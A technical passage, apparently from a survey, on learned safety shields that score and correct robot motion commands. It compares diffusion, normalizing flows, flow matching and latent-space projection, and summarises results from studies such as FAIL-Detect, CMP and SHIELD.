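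*CS-Pi* combines projection and rejection. It projects the draw to the nearest safe point, adds noise to that point, and runs the policy again from there, repeating until a draw is safe. If projection moved the draw by a distance *δ*, the window around the projected point has width *δ*/*k*, where *k* is a constant that the designers choose. The window is narrow for a draw that was almost safe, which keeps the new draw nearby, but for a draw deep inside the blocked region it is wide and may reach the other cluster. A very large *k* gives plain projection, and a *k* near zero gives rejection.

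In this test, *CS-Pi* needed about as many passes through the network as rejection did (282 and 284), because half the fresh draws were safe. It does better when safe draws are rare. In a simulated task of taking a cube from a shelf among new obstacles, rejection used 8,745 passes per run and still collided in 39% of runs, while *CS-Pi* used 271 and collided in 3%.

*CS-Pi* needs an explicit description of what is safe, which a command shield does not have. But the shield can still match the noise to the size of the problem, as *CS-Pi* does. It can start with light noise and use heavier noise only if that doesn't produce an acceptable command near the request. Heavier noise can reach other options, but it risks a change of sides.

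### The complete loop

In the pseudocode below, *q* is the alarm threshold:

```
if score(request, state) <= q:
    send request
    stop

for noise level in 0.9, 0.7, 0.5:          # light noise first
    make 10 noisy copies of request at this level
    denoise each copy, given state
    keep those with score <= r and distance to request <= D
    if any remain:
        send the one nearest to request
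        stop

if score(last accepted command, state) <= r:
    send last accepted command
else:
    run the fallback, such as a controlled stop
```

The limit *D* prevents the shield from sending a feasible command unrelated to the request. The threshold *r* for replacements can equal *q* or be stricter. If they are equal, at least one of the ten light-noise samples for the request of 2.0 passes 99% of the time. The shield then typically sends about 1.2 m/s, close to the edge of the feasible data, because the loop picks the acceptable sample nearest to an extreme request. If *r* is the score of a command 1 m/s from the mean, the typical replacement falls to about 0.9 m/s. A stricter *r* seems sensible because replacements otherwise cluster where the model has the least data.

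The second scoring step catches samples that the network failed to bring back to the feasible data, which is a risk with light noise and extreme requests. But it is a limited check, because the same network produced the sample and the score. If the network wrongly models sprinting on wet grass as feasible, it will generate sprints and then pass them. A separate classifier trained on successes and failures, like that of Ye and colleagues, would be more independent. *CMP*, by Cheng and colleagues, provides some evidence that the problem occurs in practice. It corrects commands by projection in a latent space rather than by sampling, and in two of its 45 hardware trials the robot failed because the corrected command was still unsafe.

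The last steps of the loop resemble the planning method in *Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control* (Lakshminarayanan, Phadake and colleagues, 2026). Its controller draws a batch of plans from a diffusion model, discards those that fail an explicit safety check, and picks one of the rest, for example the one closest to its previous plan. If none passes, it refines the batch a limited number of times, and if there is still no safe plan, it continues with the previous one. Continuing is reasonable only if the previous plan passed its check, the constraints haven't changed and the robot has followed the plan accurately. A shield has only an old command, not a plan, and that command was acceptable in an earlier state, so the shield should score it again before reusing it.

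A shield cannot fall back on the original command, because that is the command it has just flagged as unsafe. Some other systems that change commands can. *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?* studies one that adjusts a walking robot's commands to save energy and sends the original command whenever confidence in its correction is low, which at worst wastes some energy.

No published work appears to test this whole loop on robot commands. *CMP* is the closest because it corrects commands on a real robot, but it uses no diffusion sampling. *SafeFlow* (2026) has a similar structure, but its inputs are written instructions rather than numerical commands. It generates humanoid motions from these instructions and checks the instruction, the reliability of the generation and the finished motion before the robot moves. The checks decide whether to execute a motion, not which command to send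 instead. *To the Noise and Back* tests only replacement, while Agia and colleagues test only detection, using failure monitors.

A proper test of the loop would include simple alternatives. In the energy study, neither the learned adjustment nor a planner that used more computation did better than multiplying every command by one well-chosen constant. Replaying the same situations with different commands showed that the best choice each time could have saved 5.2% of the mechanical work, but a learned selector recovered only 0.55% beyond what issuing the same adjustments at random would have saved. Preventing falls is a different goal from saving energy, and the gains from a shield could be much larger. Still, the loop should have to beat a clamp with well-chosen limits on the same flagged commands, with fewer falls and replacements closer to what the operator asked for.

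## Flow-based models as the alternative density model

The shield could use a flow-based model instead of a diffusion model, both to score commands and to generate replacements. A flow-based model converts a command into Gaussian noise through a reversible calculation. Running the calculation backwards from newly sampled noise produces a new command. Scoring needs no random draws, so the same command in the same state always gets the same score.

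### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network *f* that maps a command *x* to a point *z* with the same number of coordinates. Training adjusts *f* until the feasible commands, after mapping, follow a standard Gaussian. The density of a command then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log *p*(*x*) = log *p*₀(*z*) + log |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|, with *z* = *f*(*x*)

Here *p*₀ is the Gaussian density. The last term, the volume term, measures how much *f* expands the space around *x*. In the speed example, the flow is *z* = 2*x*, the same doubling as in the probability-flow equation, and the volume term is log 2 everywhere.

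For an arbitrary network, the determinant would be expensive to compute and the inverse might not exist. Flows therefore stack simple layers. A common type, the coupling layer, leaves part of the command unchanged and uses it to rescale and shift the rest. For a command with forward speed *v* and turning rate *ω*, one layer could be

*v*′ = *v*, *ω*′ = *ω* exp(*a*(*v*)) + *b*(*v*)

where *a* and *b* are ordinary networks. Since *v* is unchanged, a program can recompute *a*(*v*) and *b*(*v*) and undo the layer exactly, and the layer's volume term is just *a*(*v*). The next layer swaps the roles of the two numbers. On ground with a friction coefficient of 1, the fastest possible turn is about 9.8/*v*, so a layer that multiplies *ω* by *v*/9.8 turns this curved limit into a straight edge at 1. To make the flow depend on the robot's state, engineers give the state to *a* and *b* as an extra input.

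Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2024) used such a flow in *FlowPG* to keep a controller's actions within known limits. For each task, they trained a flow on many valid actions (a million each for two of the tasks). The controller then chose a point in the noise space, and the flow converted it into an action. Of 100,000 random points, the flow mapped 99.98% to valid actions for a two-joint arm, 97% for a simulated running robot, 88% and 87% for a hopping and a walking robot, and 86% for a bike-sharing problem. On the arm task, a generative adversarial network reached 98% and a variational autoencoder 83%.

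Because a flow is invertible, the team could also measure what share of the valid actions the flow can generate. It was 98% for the arm but only 78–84% on the other tasks, where the controller lost access to about a fifth of its valid actions.

FlowPG needs an explicit formula for the constraints, both to sample valid actions for training and to correct the invalid ones that the flow still produces. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* (2024) describes this sampling as computationally demanding and instead builds the flow's mapping analytically from the known constraints. A command shield has no such formula, but it can train its flow on the recorded successes.

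### Flow matching

Flow matching replaces the stack of invertible layers with a velocity field that carries noise gradually to data. Training draws a feasible command *x*, some Gaussian noise *z* and a number *τ* between 0 and 1, and computes a point on the straight line between them:

*x*_τ = (1 − *τ*)*z* + *τx*

A network *u* takes *x*_τ, *τ* and the robot's state as input, and training reduces the squared error ‖*u* − (*x* − *z*)‖². Many lines from noise *z* to commands *x* cross at any one point, so an ideal network returns their average velocity there. Following this velocity from *τ* = 0 to *τ* = 1 turns the noise distribution into the distribution of feasible commands. To score a command, the shield starts from the command at *τ* = 1 and follows the velocity backwards to noise at *τ* = 0.

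The network needs no special structure, but the volume term becomes an integral along the path:

log *p*(*x*) = log *p*₀(*z*) − ∫₀¹ div *u* d*τ*

The divergence, div *u*, is the rate at which the velocity field spreads neighbouring points apart. Computing it exactly takes one derivative per coordinate at each step, which requires little compute for a command with three numbers but a lot for the features of a camera image.

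### Likelihood and noise length

Robot monitors based on flow matching often leave out the volume term and use the squared length of the recovered noise, ‖*z*‖², as the score. In the speed example, the score is 1 for a command 0.5 m/s above the mean and 16 for one 2.0 m/s above it. The volume term is the same for both commands, so the full log-likelihood ranks them the same way.

The two scores can disagree when the feasible commands form separate groups. Suppose the robot can step to either side of a hole, and its safe steps vary around −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. The table gives the values for an ideal flow.

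| Feasible set | Command | Squared noise length | Volume term | Log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group of speeds | 0.5 m/s above the mean | 1 | 0.69 | −0.7 |
| One group of speeds | 2.0 m/s above the mean | 16 | 0.69 | −8.2 |
| Steps around a hole | safe step at +1 | 0.45 | 1.84 | 0.7 |
| Steps around a hole | step into the hole at 0 | 0 | −47.7 | −48.6 |

By symmetry, the step into the hole maps to zero noise. Zero is the lowest possible noise length, so no threshold on noise length can flag the step. The full likelihood flags it easily, and almost all of the difference comes from the volume term.

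This failure can also occur without perfect symmetry. The noise vectors shorter than a given threshold form a ball, and a continuous invertible map turns a ball into a single connected region. A shield that uses noise length therefore always passes one connected region of commands, even if the feasible commands form several separate groups.

A related problem is that a flow always generates some commands between the groups, because Gaussian noise fills its whole space and a continuous map can stretch that space but cannot tear it. The ideal flow in this example makes the share of such commands negligible by stretching the noise around zero by a factor of about 10²⁰, which no trained network will do. If a network can stretch the noise by a factor of at most 100, at least 0.4% of its samples fall between −0.5 and +0.5, and if the limit is 10, at least 4% do.

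The full likelihood can still detect these samples. The log density at the middle of the hole could be as low as −5.5 with a maximum stretch of 100, or −3.2 with a maximum of 10. A threshold that flags the least likely 1% of safe steps would be about −2.6, so the shield could reject the step into the hole in both cases, though only narrowly with a maximum of 10.

FlowPG's results show how often a trained flow produces invalid actions, but they don't isolate this cause. The bike-sharing task had the lowest share of valid outputs, and its valid actions are isolated points because they must be whole numbers that add up to 150. But the walking robot task had almost as low a share, although its valid actions form one connected region. Most of its invalid actions were probably just outside that region.

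### FAIL-Detect

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the noise-length score for robots as part of FAIL-Detect, a system for monitoring robot arms that learn from demonstrations. FAIL-Detect uses a flow-matching model trained on the robot's observations, which are its joint readings and the features extracted from its camera images. The score, logpZO, is the squared length of the noise that the model recovers from the latest observations. It does not take the robot's planned actions into account.

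The team compared nine scores, including the full likelihood from the same type of flow, the plan-consistency score STAC, and RND, which uses the same two-network method as FIPER's observation score. None used a diffusion model. The simulated tasks were placing a nut on a rod, passing a hammer between two arms, moving a can and assembling a frame, each with and without a sudden 10 cm shift of one camera. The real-robot tasks were folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Most scores used a conformal threshold that varied over the run, with a 5% target for false alarms.

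The simulation tests with flow-matching controllers covered eight task settings and two measures of accuracy, giving 16 comparisons. logpZO was among the top three in 11 of them and the best in nine or ten (the paper gives both numbers). STAC was best in four and RND in two. On the real robots, logpZO was best in seven of 12 comparisons. The best-performing score in each setting averaged about 76% accuracy in simulation and 74% on hardware, with equal weight given to catching failures and to not flagging successes. These averages are optimistic because they use whichever score turned out best in each setting.

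logpZO was also among the three fastest scores in seven of the eight simulated settings. STAC usually raised its alarm only after a successful run would have ended, but this was partly due to its constant threshold. When the team gave STAC a time-varying threshold on the nut task, its average alarm moved from step 352 to step 119, and a successful run took 151 steps on average. Computing logpZO took 0.033–0.04 seconds per decision on a workstation graphics card, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which had to generate 256 action sequences each time.

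The main text of the paper describes following the path all the way back to noise, but its appendix gives a single-step calculation of logpZO, which changes what the score measures. At the data end of the path, the observation contains no information about the noise, so an ideal network can only predict the average velocity, which equals the observation. Subtracting this velocity from the observation gives a noise estimate of zero for every input. In the speed example, 0.5 and 2.0 would both score 0 instead of 1 and 16.

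The one-step score can therefore work only because a trained network makes larger errors on unfamiliar inputs, which is also the principle behind RND. Its success is little evidence that the full noise-length score works.

Xu and colleagues expected logpZO to work better than the full likelihood because the divergence is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Their observations had 274 to 6,732 dimensions. That difficulty hardly applies to a command with three dimensions, or even 24, so a command shield should compute the full likelihood.

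Later studies, including the FIPER comparison described earlier, were less favourable to logpZO. In each study, the team that proposed a method also ran the comparison.

### A flow model conditioned on actions

A flow can also score the next observation given what came before it. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* presents FoMo-FD, a monitor for surgical robots. Its model receives compressed versions of four past camera images and the next four commanded actions, and learns the distribution of the image that should follow. When the actual image arrives, the monitor maps it back to noise and uses the squared length of that noise vector as the score.

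FoMo-FD uses four passes through the network, which make up one step of the Runge–Kutta method for solving such equations. In the speed example, one such step gives *z* = 1.98*x*, close to the exact 2*x*, so the scores are 0.98 and 15.7. Four passes may therefore be enough when the feasible commands form one simple group.

The team tested two tasks in simulation, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, and two on a real robot with synthetic tissue, pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt. There were 80 successful runs and 320 failed ones. The team deliberately caused 230 of the failures, for example by moving an object or changing how the robot carried out its commands.

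With a camera on the robot's wrist, FoMo-FD detected 95.6% of the failures and logpZO detected 61.9%, both with false alarms in 2.5% of the successful runs. FoMo-FD took 0.98 seconds on average to raise an alarm after a failure began. With a fixed camera, FoMo-FD detected 46.2% of the failures and logpZO detected 47.2%. With the wrist camera, FoMo-FD detected 87.8% of the natural failures and 98.7% of the deliberate ones.

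Wrist-camera detection fell to 83.4% without the commanded actions as an input, and to 19.7% when the team kept the original model but scored the distance between the actual image and a single predicted one. There can be several normal outcomes, and the distance to one prediction penalises all the others. A command shield has the same problem if it compares a request with only one generated command.

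FoMo-FD is closer to a command shield than logpZO is, because it scores an outside input given the current situation. But when needle runs began from an unusual position, FoMo-FD with the fixed camera caught only 3 of 20 failures, while logpZO caught 19. The researchers suggest that an abnormal history can weaken FoMo-FD's score. Similarly, a flow given an unfamiliar robot state may produce a misleading density for every command, so a shield may need a separate check on the state.

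### When unfamiliar data look more probable

Flows became notorious for assigning some unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The flow needed 3.46 bits per dimension to describe new photographs of the same kind but only 2.39 for photographs of house numbers (fewer bits mean a higher likelihood). Two other types of model showed the same effect, but a flow trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles.

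The noise term alone ranked the images mostly as expected, and the volume term reversed the order. But a flow trained with the same volume term for every image still gave the house numbers the higher likelihood, so the volume term cannot be the whole explanation.

Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that the house numbers "sit inside" the training data, with about the same average pixel values and less variation. In the speed example, the same would be true if each coordinate had the same mean for familiar and unfamiliar commands, but a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar commands and 0.25 for unfamiliar ones. Under a perfect model, a random unfamiliar command would then be more probable than a random familiar one 70% of the time with one coordinate, 86% with three and 99.9% with 24.

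*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) explains the effect through entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Under a perfect model, unfamiliar data have a higher average log-likelihood than the training data if their entropy is lower by more than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the two distributions are. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, argue instead that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which are similar across many kinds of images. Le Lan and Dinh use their argument about coordinates to argue that even a perfect density need not be a good test of familiarity.

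There is some evidence that the effect is rare in data more like commands. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a flow on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. Its average AUROC was 85.8%, the highest of the 14 methods tested. It did worse than guessing on only one dataset, where most of the other methods did too. They attribute the effect's rarity to the tables' lower dimension and weaker correlations between columns.

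Their main flow has a fixed volume term, so it ranks inputs by the noise term alone. With Gaussian noise, the density of such a flow has only one peak, so it can't represent two separate groups of safe commands. The fixed-volume flow did better overall than one with a variable volume term, which suggests that few of these datasets required the model to detect anomalies in a gap between normal groups. A command shield may well have to detect unsafe commands that lie between groups of safe ones.

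Low dimension also does not protect completely. When Kim and colleagues reduced each image to 30 values, flows trained on three sets of photographs still detected images of house numbers with AUROCs of only 31%, 35% and 47%. With 1,024 values, the AUROCs were 23%, 8% and 12%. A *CMP* command has 24 values, many of which are probably strongly correlated because they describe four successive gripper poses.

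For a shield, high density near the middle of the data is often harmless. Commands with less variation than usual are mostly gentle, and the shield should pass them if they are feasible. The dangerous commands are infeasible ones inside the normal range, such as the step into the hole. With three numbers and a well-trained flow, the paradox seems unlikely to cause much trouble, but with 24 numbers the designers would have to test for it using failed commands. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) lists several remedies, including the ratio to a background model discussed earlier.

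### Choosing between flows and diffusion

Flow matching and diffusion differ less than their names suggest. If x̂ is an ideal denoiser's estimate of the clean command, the ideal velocity is

*u* = (x̂ − *x*_τ) / (1 − *τ*)

A flow-matching network can therefore act as a denoiser. In the speed example, its reconstruction errors at *τ* = 0.5 are 0.20 and 2.60, the same as the diffusion model's at ᾱ = 0.5. Engineers can train one network and then choose among reconstruction error, noise length and likelihood.

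A normalizing flow has the clearest advantage for likelihood because it gives an exact value in one pass and is trained to maximise that value directly. Flow matching and diffusion both need several passes and must also calculate the divergence, and small errors accumulate along the path. Reconstruction error needs only one pass per noisy copy, and the copies can run as a single batch, whereas the steps along a path must run in sequence. The one-step logpZO took longer than the 20 milliseconds a shield has for each check, but it processed hundreds of numbers, so a network for commands could be much smaller and faster.

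The quality of the generated commands is harder to compare. Xu and colleagues trained flow-matching and diffusion controllers with the same settings, taken from earlier work on diffusion. With the normal camera position, flow matching and diffusion succeeded in 90% and 93% of runs on the nut task, 85% and 84% on the hammer task, 98% each on the can task, and 77% and 82% on the frame task. After the camera moved, diffusion did better on the hammer task (76% compared with 63%) and the can task (95% compared with 84%). Diffusion controllers took much longer to generate actions, so they were run only an eighth as often. These results concern actions rather than commands, but they give no reason to expect better samples from flow matching.

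Both types of model have trouble when the feasible commands form separate groups. Like a flow, a diffusion sampler is a continuous function of all its random draws, so it also leaves some probability in the gap between groups. Reconstruction error can miss commands in this gap at high noise levels, and noise length can miss them however well the network is trained. The full likelihood is the safest of the three measures for detecting these commands, whichever model computes it.

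The robot studies do not show which score would work best in practice, because none of them tested both diffusion reconstruction and a flow-based score. Agia and colleagues tested diffusion reconstruction, while the FAIL-Detect, FIPER and FoMo-FD comparisons included flow-based scores. STAC appears in both groups of studies, but its accuracy varied too much between them to use it as a baseline for comparing their results.

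## Autoencoders and projection in latent space

A shield can also compress each command into a few numbers, then check and correct the command in that compressed form. Moving a rejected command back inside the boundary takes one multiplication, so this shield needs no sampling. Researchers have run this kind of shield on walking robots.

### Variational autoencoders and their two scores

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a command *x* into a point *z* with fewer coordinates, and a decoder, which turns *z* back into an estimate x̂ of the command. The space of possible points *z* is the latent space. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of a Gaussian, and the program draws *z* from it. Training minimises

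‖*x* − x̂‖² + *λ* KL(*N*(*μ*, *σ*²) ‖ *N*(0, *I*))

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and *λ* is a weight that the designers choose. The squared error forces *z* to retain the information needed to rebuild the command. The divergence pulls the latent points of the training commands towards a standard Gaussian, so distance from the origin becomes a rough measure of unfamiliarity. A conditional VAE also gives both networks the robot's state.

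A shield can score a command by its reconstruction error or by its distance from the training commands in latent space. Suppose all the training commands come from a robot walking around a circle with a radius of 2 m at up to 2 m/s. The turning rate in rad/s is then always half the speed in m/s, so the commands lie on a line, which a linear autoencoder with one latent coordinate can learn. It rebuilds a command for 10 m/s and 5 rad/s perfectly because that command is on the line, but its latent point is five times as far along the line as that of the fastest training command. A command for 1 m/s with a turn of 0.5 rad/s in the opposite direction has the same latent point as a training command for 0.6 m/s and 0.3 rad/s. The decoder rebuilds it as that training command, so only the reconstruction error shows that it is unusual.

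Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, found the same weakness in images. They trained each autoencoder on one handwritten digit. The one trained on zeros rebuilt some other digits more accurately than it did about half of the new zeros. They then added to the reconstruction error the Mahalanobis distance in latent space, which is the number of standard deviations from the mean, adjusted for correlations between coordinates. The combined score raised AUROC for eight of the ten digits, for example from 77.8% to 83.6% for the network trained on eights, but lowered it from 92.0% to 80.2% for fives.

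Reconstruction error alone is a risky way to detect anomalies. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct anomalies far from the normal data, and warns about relying on them in safety-critical applications. Engineers have used reconstruction error at runtime, for example in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020).

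Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, used latent distance to decide when to stop trusting a learned controller for a particle accelerator. Their VAE compresses 16,000 measurements of the simulated beam into three numbers. When they moved one magnet, both the latent distance and the reconstruction error rose. If the latent distance exceeds a threshold, their design switches to a slower controller that adapts by trial and error. The evidence is a plot of 128 beam profiles, and they did not measure a detection rate. Switching controllers is a fallback and does not correct the learned controller's command.

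### Correcting a command with one multiplication

If the acceptable latent points form a ball of radius *R* around the origin, the shield can correct a command by moving its latent point straight towards the origin until it reaches the surface of the ball:

*z*_safe = *z* min(1, *R*/‖*z*‖)

Points already inside the ball don't move. In the speed example, the latent coordinate could be *z* = 2*x*. With *R* = 2.58, a request for 2 m/s above the mean has *z* = 4, which the rule reduces to 2.58, or 1.29 m/s. The clamp gives the same answer. A request for 0.5 m/s passes unchanged, whereas partial noising would reduce it.

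The rule works only if every point in the ball is safe. In the example of the hole, a single latent coordinate could put the safe steps at −1 and +1 and the step into the hole at the origin, where commands should be safest under the rule. With more coordinates, an encoder could bend the line of commands so that both safe steps lie near the origin and the step into the hole lies outside the ball. But training with the ordinary VAE loss does not favor such an encoding, because the training data contain no steps into the hole.

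### Competence Manifold Projection

Competence Manifold Projection, the method in *CMP*, uses failures to arrange the latent space. Cheng and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train an encoder and a walking controller together. The encoder maps a 24-number command and the robot's state to a six-dimensional latent point. The controller receives this point and the state, and outputs targets for the robot's 18 joints. It takes the place of the decoder, so no network reconstructs the original command.

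The safety estimator, described earlier, predicts the probability *W* that the robot can stay safe if all later commands are the best available. Searching for the best next command at every training step would take too long, so the team uses the latent origin instead. In a check on 100 states, the estimate at the origin averaged 2.5% below the best the search found, and was at worst 5.2% below.

The team proves that the ideal targets never overstate the true probability, because the commands in a recorded run can't do better than the best possible ones. The trained network can still overestimate it, so the team compared its estimates with five people's judgements of whether the robot could still avoid a fall in each of 500 simulated states. When the estimator gave a probability below 0.6, 97.7% of the votes were for an inevitable fall. When it gave one above 0.8, 97.6% were for a possible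 recovery. Nearly a quarter of the votes concerned states between these values, where people were much more divided. The test checked the estimator's assessment of states, not its ability to compare two commands in the same state.

The safety estimate then determines how far from the origin each command should lie. An ordinary VAE pulls every latent point towards a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. CMP replaces this with a standard deviation of

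1 / (*W* + 1 − *W̄*)³

where *W̄* is the average safety estimate in the current training batch, and upper and lower limits prevent extreme values. If *W̄* is 0.9, a command with *W* = 0.9 gets a standard deviation of 1, while one with *W* = 0.5 gets 4.6. Random points from a six-dimensional Gaussian typically lie about 2.4 standard deviations from the origin, so training pushes dangerous commands outwards. The result is good but imperfect. When the team compared pairs of latent points, the one farther from the origin had the lower safety estimate 94% of the time.

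At runtime the shield no longer needs the estimator. It computes the length of *z*, applies the rule above, and passes the result directly to the controller. Choosing *R* still requires experiments, because *W* is based on the best possible later commands, whereas an operator may keep sending bad ones. The team tried several radii and measured survival over whole runs. This took less than five minutes.

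### What the boundary costs

The table adds results for CMP and two other shields in the simulation described earlier. The unprotected controller was UMI-on-Legs, an earlier system for legged robots with arms. The other two shields are Latent Shielding, which intervenes abruptly when a learned safety value crosses a threshold, and Neural CBF, which uses a learned control barrier function. Position error is the average distance between the gripper and its target.

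| Method | Ordinary survival | Ordinary position error | Rear-target survival | Sensor-failure survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMI-on-Legs | 85.3% | 4.9 cm | 4.7% | 6.9% |
| Latent Shielding | 90.9% | 4.4 cm | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Neural CBF | 95.9% | 5.4 cm | 7.1% | 19.8% |
| CMP, *R* = 1.0 | 84.2% | 15.6 cm | 82.5% | 56.7% |
| CMP, *R* = 1.5 | 95.2% | 6.0 cm | 62.4% | 49.7% |
| CMP, *R* = 2.0 | 94.7% | 4.5 cm | 46.9% | 40.3% |
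| CMP, *R* = 3.0 | 94.7% | 3.8 cm | 26.3% | 29.3% |
| CMP, *R* = 100 | 94.9% | 3.5 cm | 5.1% | 16.1% |

The team chose *R* = 2.0, which raised rear-target survival tenfold without harming ordinary use. Reducing *R* to 1.0 raised rear-target survival to 82.5%, but it more than tripled the position error on ordinary targets and made the robot fail on them more often.

The last row shows how much of the improvement came from projection, because a radius of 100 should leave almost every command unchanged. With rear targets, survival at this radius was 5.1%, so projection accounted for nearly all of the gain. With sensor failure, it was 16.1%, more than double that of UMI-on-Legs, so some of the gain came from training the controller differently.

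The robot can also survive without completing its task. At *R* = 2.0, the average position error for rear targets was 79 cm. The robot stayed up partly by abandoning targets it couldn't reach safely. A shield should do this, but a planner that relies on the gripper reaching its target would need this information.

Safety labels alone did not produce this trade-off. One variant used the estimator to decide which commands to pull towards the origin, but did not arrange the rest by danger. With a small radius, this variant did worse than a plain conditional VAE trained without safety estimates.

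Cheng and colleagues also compared CMP with a carefully designed clamp. On rear targets, survival was 90.2% with the clamp and 46.9% with CMP. But when the robot had to follow familiar paths in reverse, survival was only 33.0% with the clamp, compared with 65.2% with CMP and 19.0% with the unprotected controller. Training the controller on additional rear targets gave results similar to the clamp's (87.0% and 30.2%), but increased ordinary orientation errors by about a quarter. A simple rule can be the better choice when engineers know which bad commands to expect, but the latent method is more useful for failures that nobody has written a rule for.

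The team tested each method three times on 15 tasks, using a real four-legged robot with an arm. Five tasks were ordinary, five moderately unusual and five extreme, such as tracking a target behind the robot or jumping far sideways. The robot survived all 15 ordinary trials with CMP, compared with 12 for both UMI-on-Legs and Neural CBF. In the 30 unusual and extreme trials, it survived 27 with CMP, 15 with Neural CBF, 8 with Latent Shielding and none with UMI-on-Legs. One of CMP's three failures occurred because the estimator overestimated safety and the robot began to oscillate. In the other two, the corrected command was still unsafe.

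The samples are small and the team chose the tasks, but the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. These results are also the best hardware evidence that correcting commands can keep a robot with a learned controller upright.

### A separate boundary for each kind of movement

A single ball forces all safe commands into one connected region. The filter in *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5*, by Cheng and colleagues, avoids this by using four Gaussians, each of which can cover a different kind of movement. A human operator or planner sends the humanoid a short window of whole-body motion, which an encoder reduces from 440 numbers to 64 latent coordinates. The controller predicts the Gaussians from up to 187 time steps, or about 3.7 seconds, of sensor readings and commands.

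The filter finds the Gaussian most likely to have produced the command and measures the Mahalanobis distance *M* from its mean *μ*. If *M* is greater than 3, it replaces the latent point with

*μ* + (3/*M*)(*z* − *μ*)

For the robot that can step to either side of a hole, suppose there are Gaussians centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A request for −0.2 is eight standard deviations from −1, so the filter moves it to −0.7, which is three standard deviations from −1. The filter never moves this request to the right-hand side, whereas partial noising sometimes does. But projection always stops at the boundary, so −0.7 is still unusually far from the safe steps in the data.

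A radius of 3 is also much stricter in 64 dimensions than in one. If commands followed one of the predicted Gaussians, their typical distance from its mean would be √64 = 8. The filter would then alter nearly every command, shrinking its difference from the mean to about three eighths of its original size. Yet increasing the radius beyond 3 barely changed ordinary tracking error. The real commands may therefore lie closer to the predicted means than samples from the Gaussians would, or the controller may be insensitive to such corrections.

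The team tested the complete system on 136 simulated motions that were physically implausible, for example because they required a missing chair or made the robot's limbs collide. It succeeded on 83.1%, compared with 70.6% for the best of three other humanoid controllers. It also stayed closest to the requested motions.

The ablations don't show how much of this is due to the filter. One ablation removed the filter, the predictions it depends on, and the training that starts from fallen poses. Success on implausible motions fell by 18.4 percentage points, to 64.7%, but success on ordinary motions fell by 16.2 points too, so much of the loss may come from a weaker controller. Removing the terrain data left success on implausible motions almost unchanged, at 83.8%.

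The radius test is more specific to the filter. Tightening the radius from 3 to 1 raised success on implausible motions by only 2.2 percentage points, or three of the 136 clips, while position error on ordinary motions rose from 76.6 mm to 123.3 mm. The team also simulated one spinning kick, which the robot attempted and fell without the filter, but with the filter it made the requested turn and suppressed the kick. This demonstrates the intended behaviour, though in only one example. The team acknowledges that the filter detects unfamiliar behaviour, not physical risk.

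### SHIELD and the robot's tracking error

*SHIELD* (Yang, Werner et al., 2025) uses a conditional VAE to predict how a humanoid's actual movement will differ from its command, given the last four commands and positions. The team trained the VAE on about six minutes of real walking for each of two controllers, without changing either one.

SHIELD first subtracts the average predicted error from the command. If the robot tends to walk 0.1 m/s too fast, a request for 0.5 m/s becomes 0.4 m/s. A safety filter then finds the closest command that satisfies

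E[*h*(next position)] ≥ *α* *h*(current position)

where E means the expected value over the predicted errors and *h* is positive when the robot is clear of obstacles. The number *α* lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the filter more cautious. The team calculates it from the risk of collision they are willing to accept over a fixed number of steps. Where the predicted error is more variable, the filter leaves more room.

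In tests with fixed obstacles, a humanoid that simply followed its planned path sometimes made contact with them. With a standard barrier filter, which ignored the tracking error, the robot either collided or took almost twice as long to reach the goal. SHIELD got the robot past the obstacles and, in outdoor tests, kept it away from pedestrians.

The probability bound depends on the accuracy of the learned error model and on limits estimated from data. The proof covers one obstacle, although the experiments included several. SHIELD also does not check whether the robot can carry out a command without falling. It has no score for unfamiliar commands and does not project anything in latent space. A command to move at 10 m/s across an empty field could satisfy the obstacle constraint, even though the error model would have to extrapolate far beyond its six minutes of walking data. SHIELD is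 therefore evidence that a layer above a finished controller can adjust commands, but not that it can detect infeasible ones.

### Whether diffusion is too slow

None of these studies tested a diffusion shield. Cheng and colleagues reject iterative sampling methods as too slow for control loops faster than 50 Hz, but they cite other work for this claim and did not run a diffusion method themselves.

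In an earlier study from the group behind SHIELD, *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety* (2023), Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues trained a conditional VAE and a diffusion model to predict random disturbances to a simple simulated system. The average errors in the predicted mean were 0.045 for the VAE and 0.059 for diffusion, and the errors in the predicted covariance were 0.095 and 0.103. Diffusion was nearly a hundred times slower, which is why Yang and colleagues chose a VAE for SHIELD, although they note that diffusion or flow matching would also fit their framework.

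This comparison put diffusion at a disadvantage. The true disturbances followed a single Gaussian in each state, so a more flexible model had no separate groups to capture. Each estimate also used 10,000 samples, while a shield might need only ten. Samplers have since become faster. *PredActor* (2026) runs a two-step diffusion controller on a humanoid's onboard computer in a median of about 17 ms, and *BeyondMimic* takes about 20 ms for 20 steps on a separate computer.

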